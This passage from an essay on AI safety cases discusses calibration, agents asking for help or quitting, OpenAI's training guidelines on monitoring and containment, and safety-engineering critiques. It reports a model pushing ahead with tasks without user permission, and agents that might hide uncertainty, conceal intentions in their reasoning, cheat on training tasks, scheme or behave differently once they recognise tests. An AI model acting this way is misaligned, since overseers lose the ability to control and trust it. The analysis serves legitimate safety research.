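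That rule is sensible when a mistake mainly wastes time, as it often does in these games. It would not help an agent about to delete the wrong database, because nothing would look wrong until the data was gone.

The probability that a language model gives to its own answer might indicate when the answer is unreliable. Plaut and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, these probabilities closely match actual accuracy after pre-training, but no longer do after the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The chatbot's probabilities still help to predict which answers are right, so a developer could use them to decide which answers a person should check first, but can't assume that a 99% probability means a 1% error rate.

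An agent can also stop. Plaut and colleagues told language-model agents that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised safety by 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The benefit is large for a few added sentences, but it is an average over test scenarios and doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the agents still do harm. Plaut and Sarah Liaw also have a theoretical result, under stronger assumptions, for agents that have a safe fallback but no mentor. Doing nothing is a safe fallback for many office tasks, but not for a car on a motorway.

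Some current systems don't ask often enough. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model pushed ahead with tasks without the user's permission, according to a report that thezvi relays in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Asking too often also causes trouble. If a chatbot handles 100 million messages a day and asks about one in 10,000, someone has to answer 10,000 questions a day, and some of them can't wait.

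Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty and not ask for help. He intends the method as part of training rather than as a way to catch such an agent after release. But training an agent to ask for help leaves the same ambiguity as other training, since the agent could learn to ask only until deployment. An assessor would also need other evidence about groups of agents, which can do harm together even if each one is safe alone.

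### What OpenAI wants documented before training continues

None of these proposals is ready to serve as the main argument in a safety case for a leading model. Developers of such models have started to set out what they would accept in the meantime. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

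The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. During training, developers should:

- clean up the training tasks and avoid rewarding a model for cheating on them
- track how often a model recognizes that it is in a test, and set levels at which they block further progress
- keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions there
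- have models attack the test environment to find ways out
- keep records that nobody can alter
- run a live monitor that catches nearly all misaligned actions and can pause the run automatically

Much of this would be useful even if developers never learned to predict what a model will do in new situations. A secure environment limits the harm from any behavior, expected or not. This resembles the last claim in the debate sketch, that the system can't do much damage even when it errs. The guidelines on rewards and tests are meant to influence or check what the model learns, but they don't include an argument that good behavior in training will continue outside training.

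In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, so it depends heavily on isolation and trains its most capable models without live internet access. As a model moves from research to use by employees and then by customers, alignment and other controls replace isolation. OpenAI therefore relies more on generalization just as the inputs become more varied and fewer barriers remain.

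The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, but by November OpenAI described safety cases as already in use and required a safety review at each stage up to release. thezvi was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough, though he thought fully implementing it would be a big improvement on current practice.

### Safe because of how it was built

Safety engineers had already criticized how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that most such work is about whether a finished model is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument for its safety. They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. They also object to writing a separate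 case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's reviews now cover more of a model's life, but they would satisfy this objection only if someone also tracks risks across the stages.

Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards thin. Some AI researchers count only catastrophes as hazards, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal is then a hazard only once the damage reaches that level, and who decides. Safety engineers would instead list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and have a named person accept responsibility for the risk that remains. In Britain, that person has to make the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

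The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because its main evidence is about training. But it focuses on one hazard, sabotaged research, and leaves other hazards, such as a system manipulating the researchers who consult it, to separate arguments.

The comparison with engines is imperfect because an engineer who thickens a fan blade can calculate how much more force it will withstand, while a developer who removes some documents from the training data or changes a reward usually can't calculate how the model's behavior will change. Inoculation prompting, for example, seemed at first to fix the problem but sometimes only hid it. A complete record of training decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a neural network than a complete record of design decisions is for an engine. A causal explanation of what each training decision does would strengthen that evidence, but Feakins and colleagues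 don't offer one. As an example of reducing a risk, they cite work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That figure comes from tests, so it could also have fallen because the model got better at recognizing them.

Some AI researchers think safety cases could do harm. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing them is bad for developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risks throughout development. They agree that a bad one can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only approves a decision the company has already made. An outside assessor could guard against this by asking what result would have stopped the training run.

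OpenAI has since proposed limits that could make such a refusal easier. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company suggested developers should agree on industry-wide thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing them. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI proposed using *perplexity* alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks.

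Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a loss of 2 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 7.4. The company would treat a lower perplexity as a sign of greater capability, and therefore as a reason to demand more safeguards, not as proof that the model is safe. But the OLMo 3 checkpoints had almost the same loss and behaved very differently on unfamiliar tasks. An agreed perplexity threshold could determine when developers must submit a new safety case, but they would still need other evidence to decide whether the model passes.
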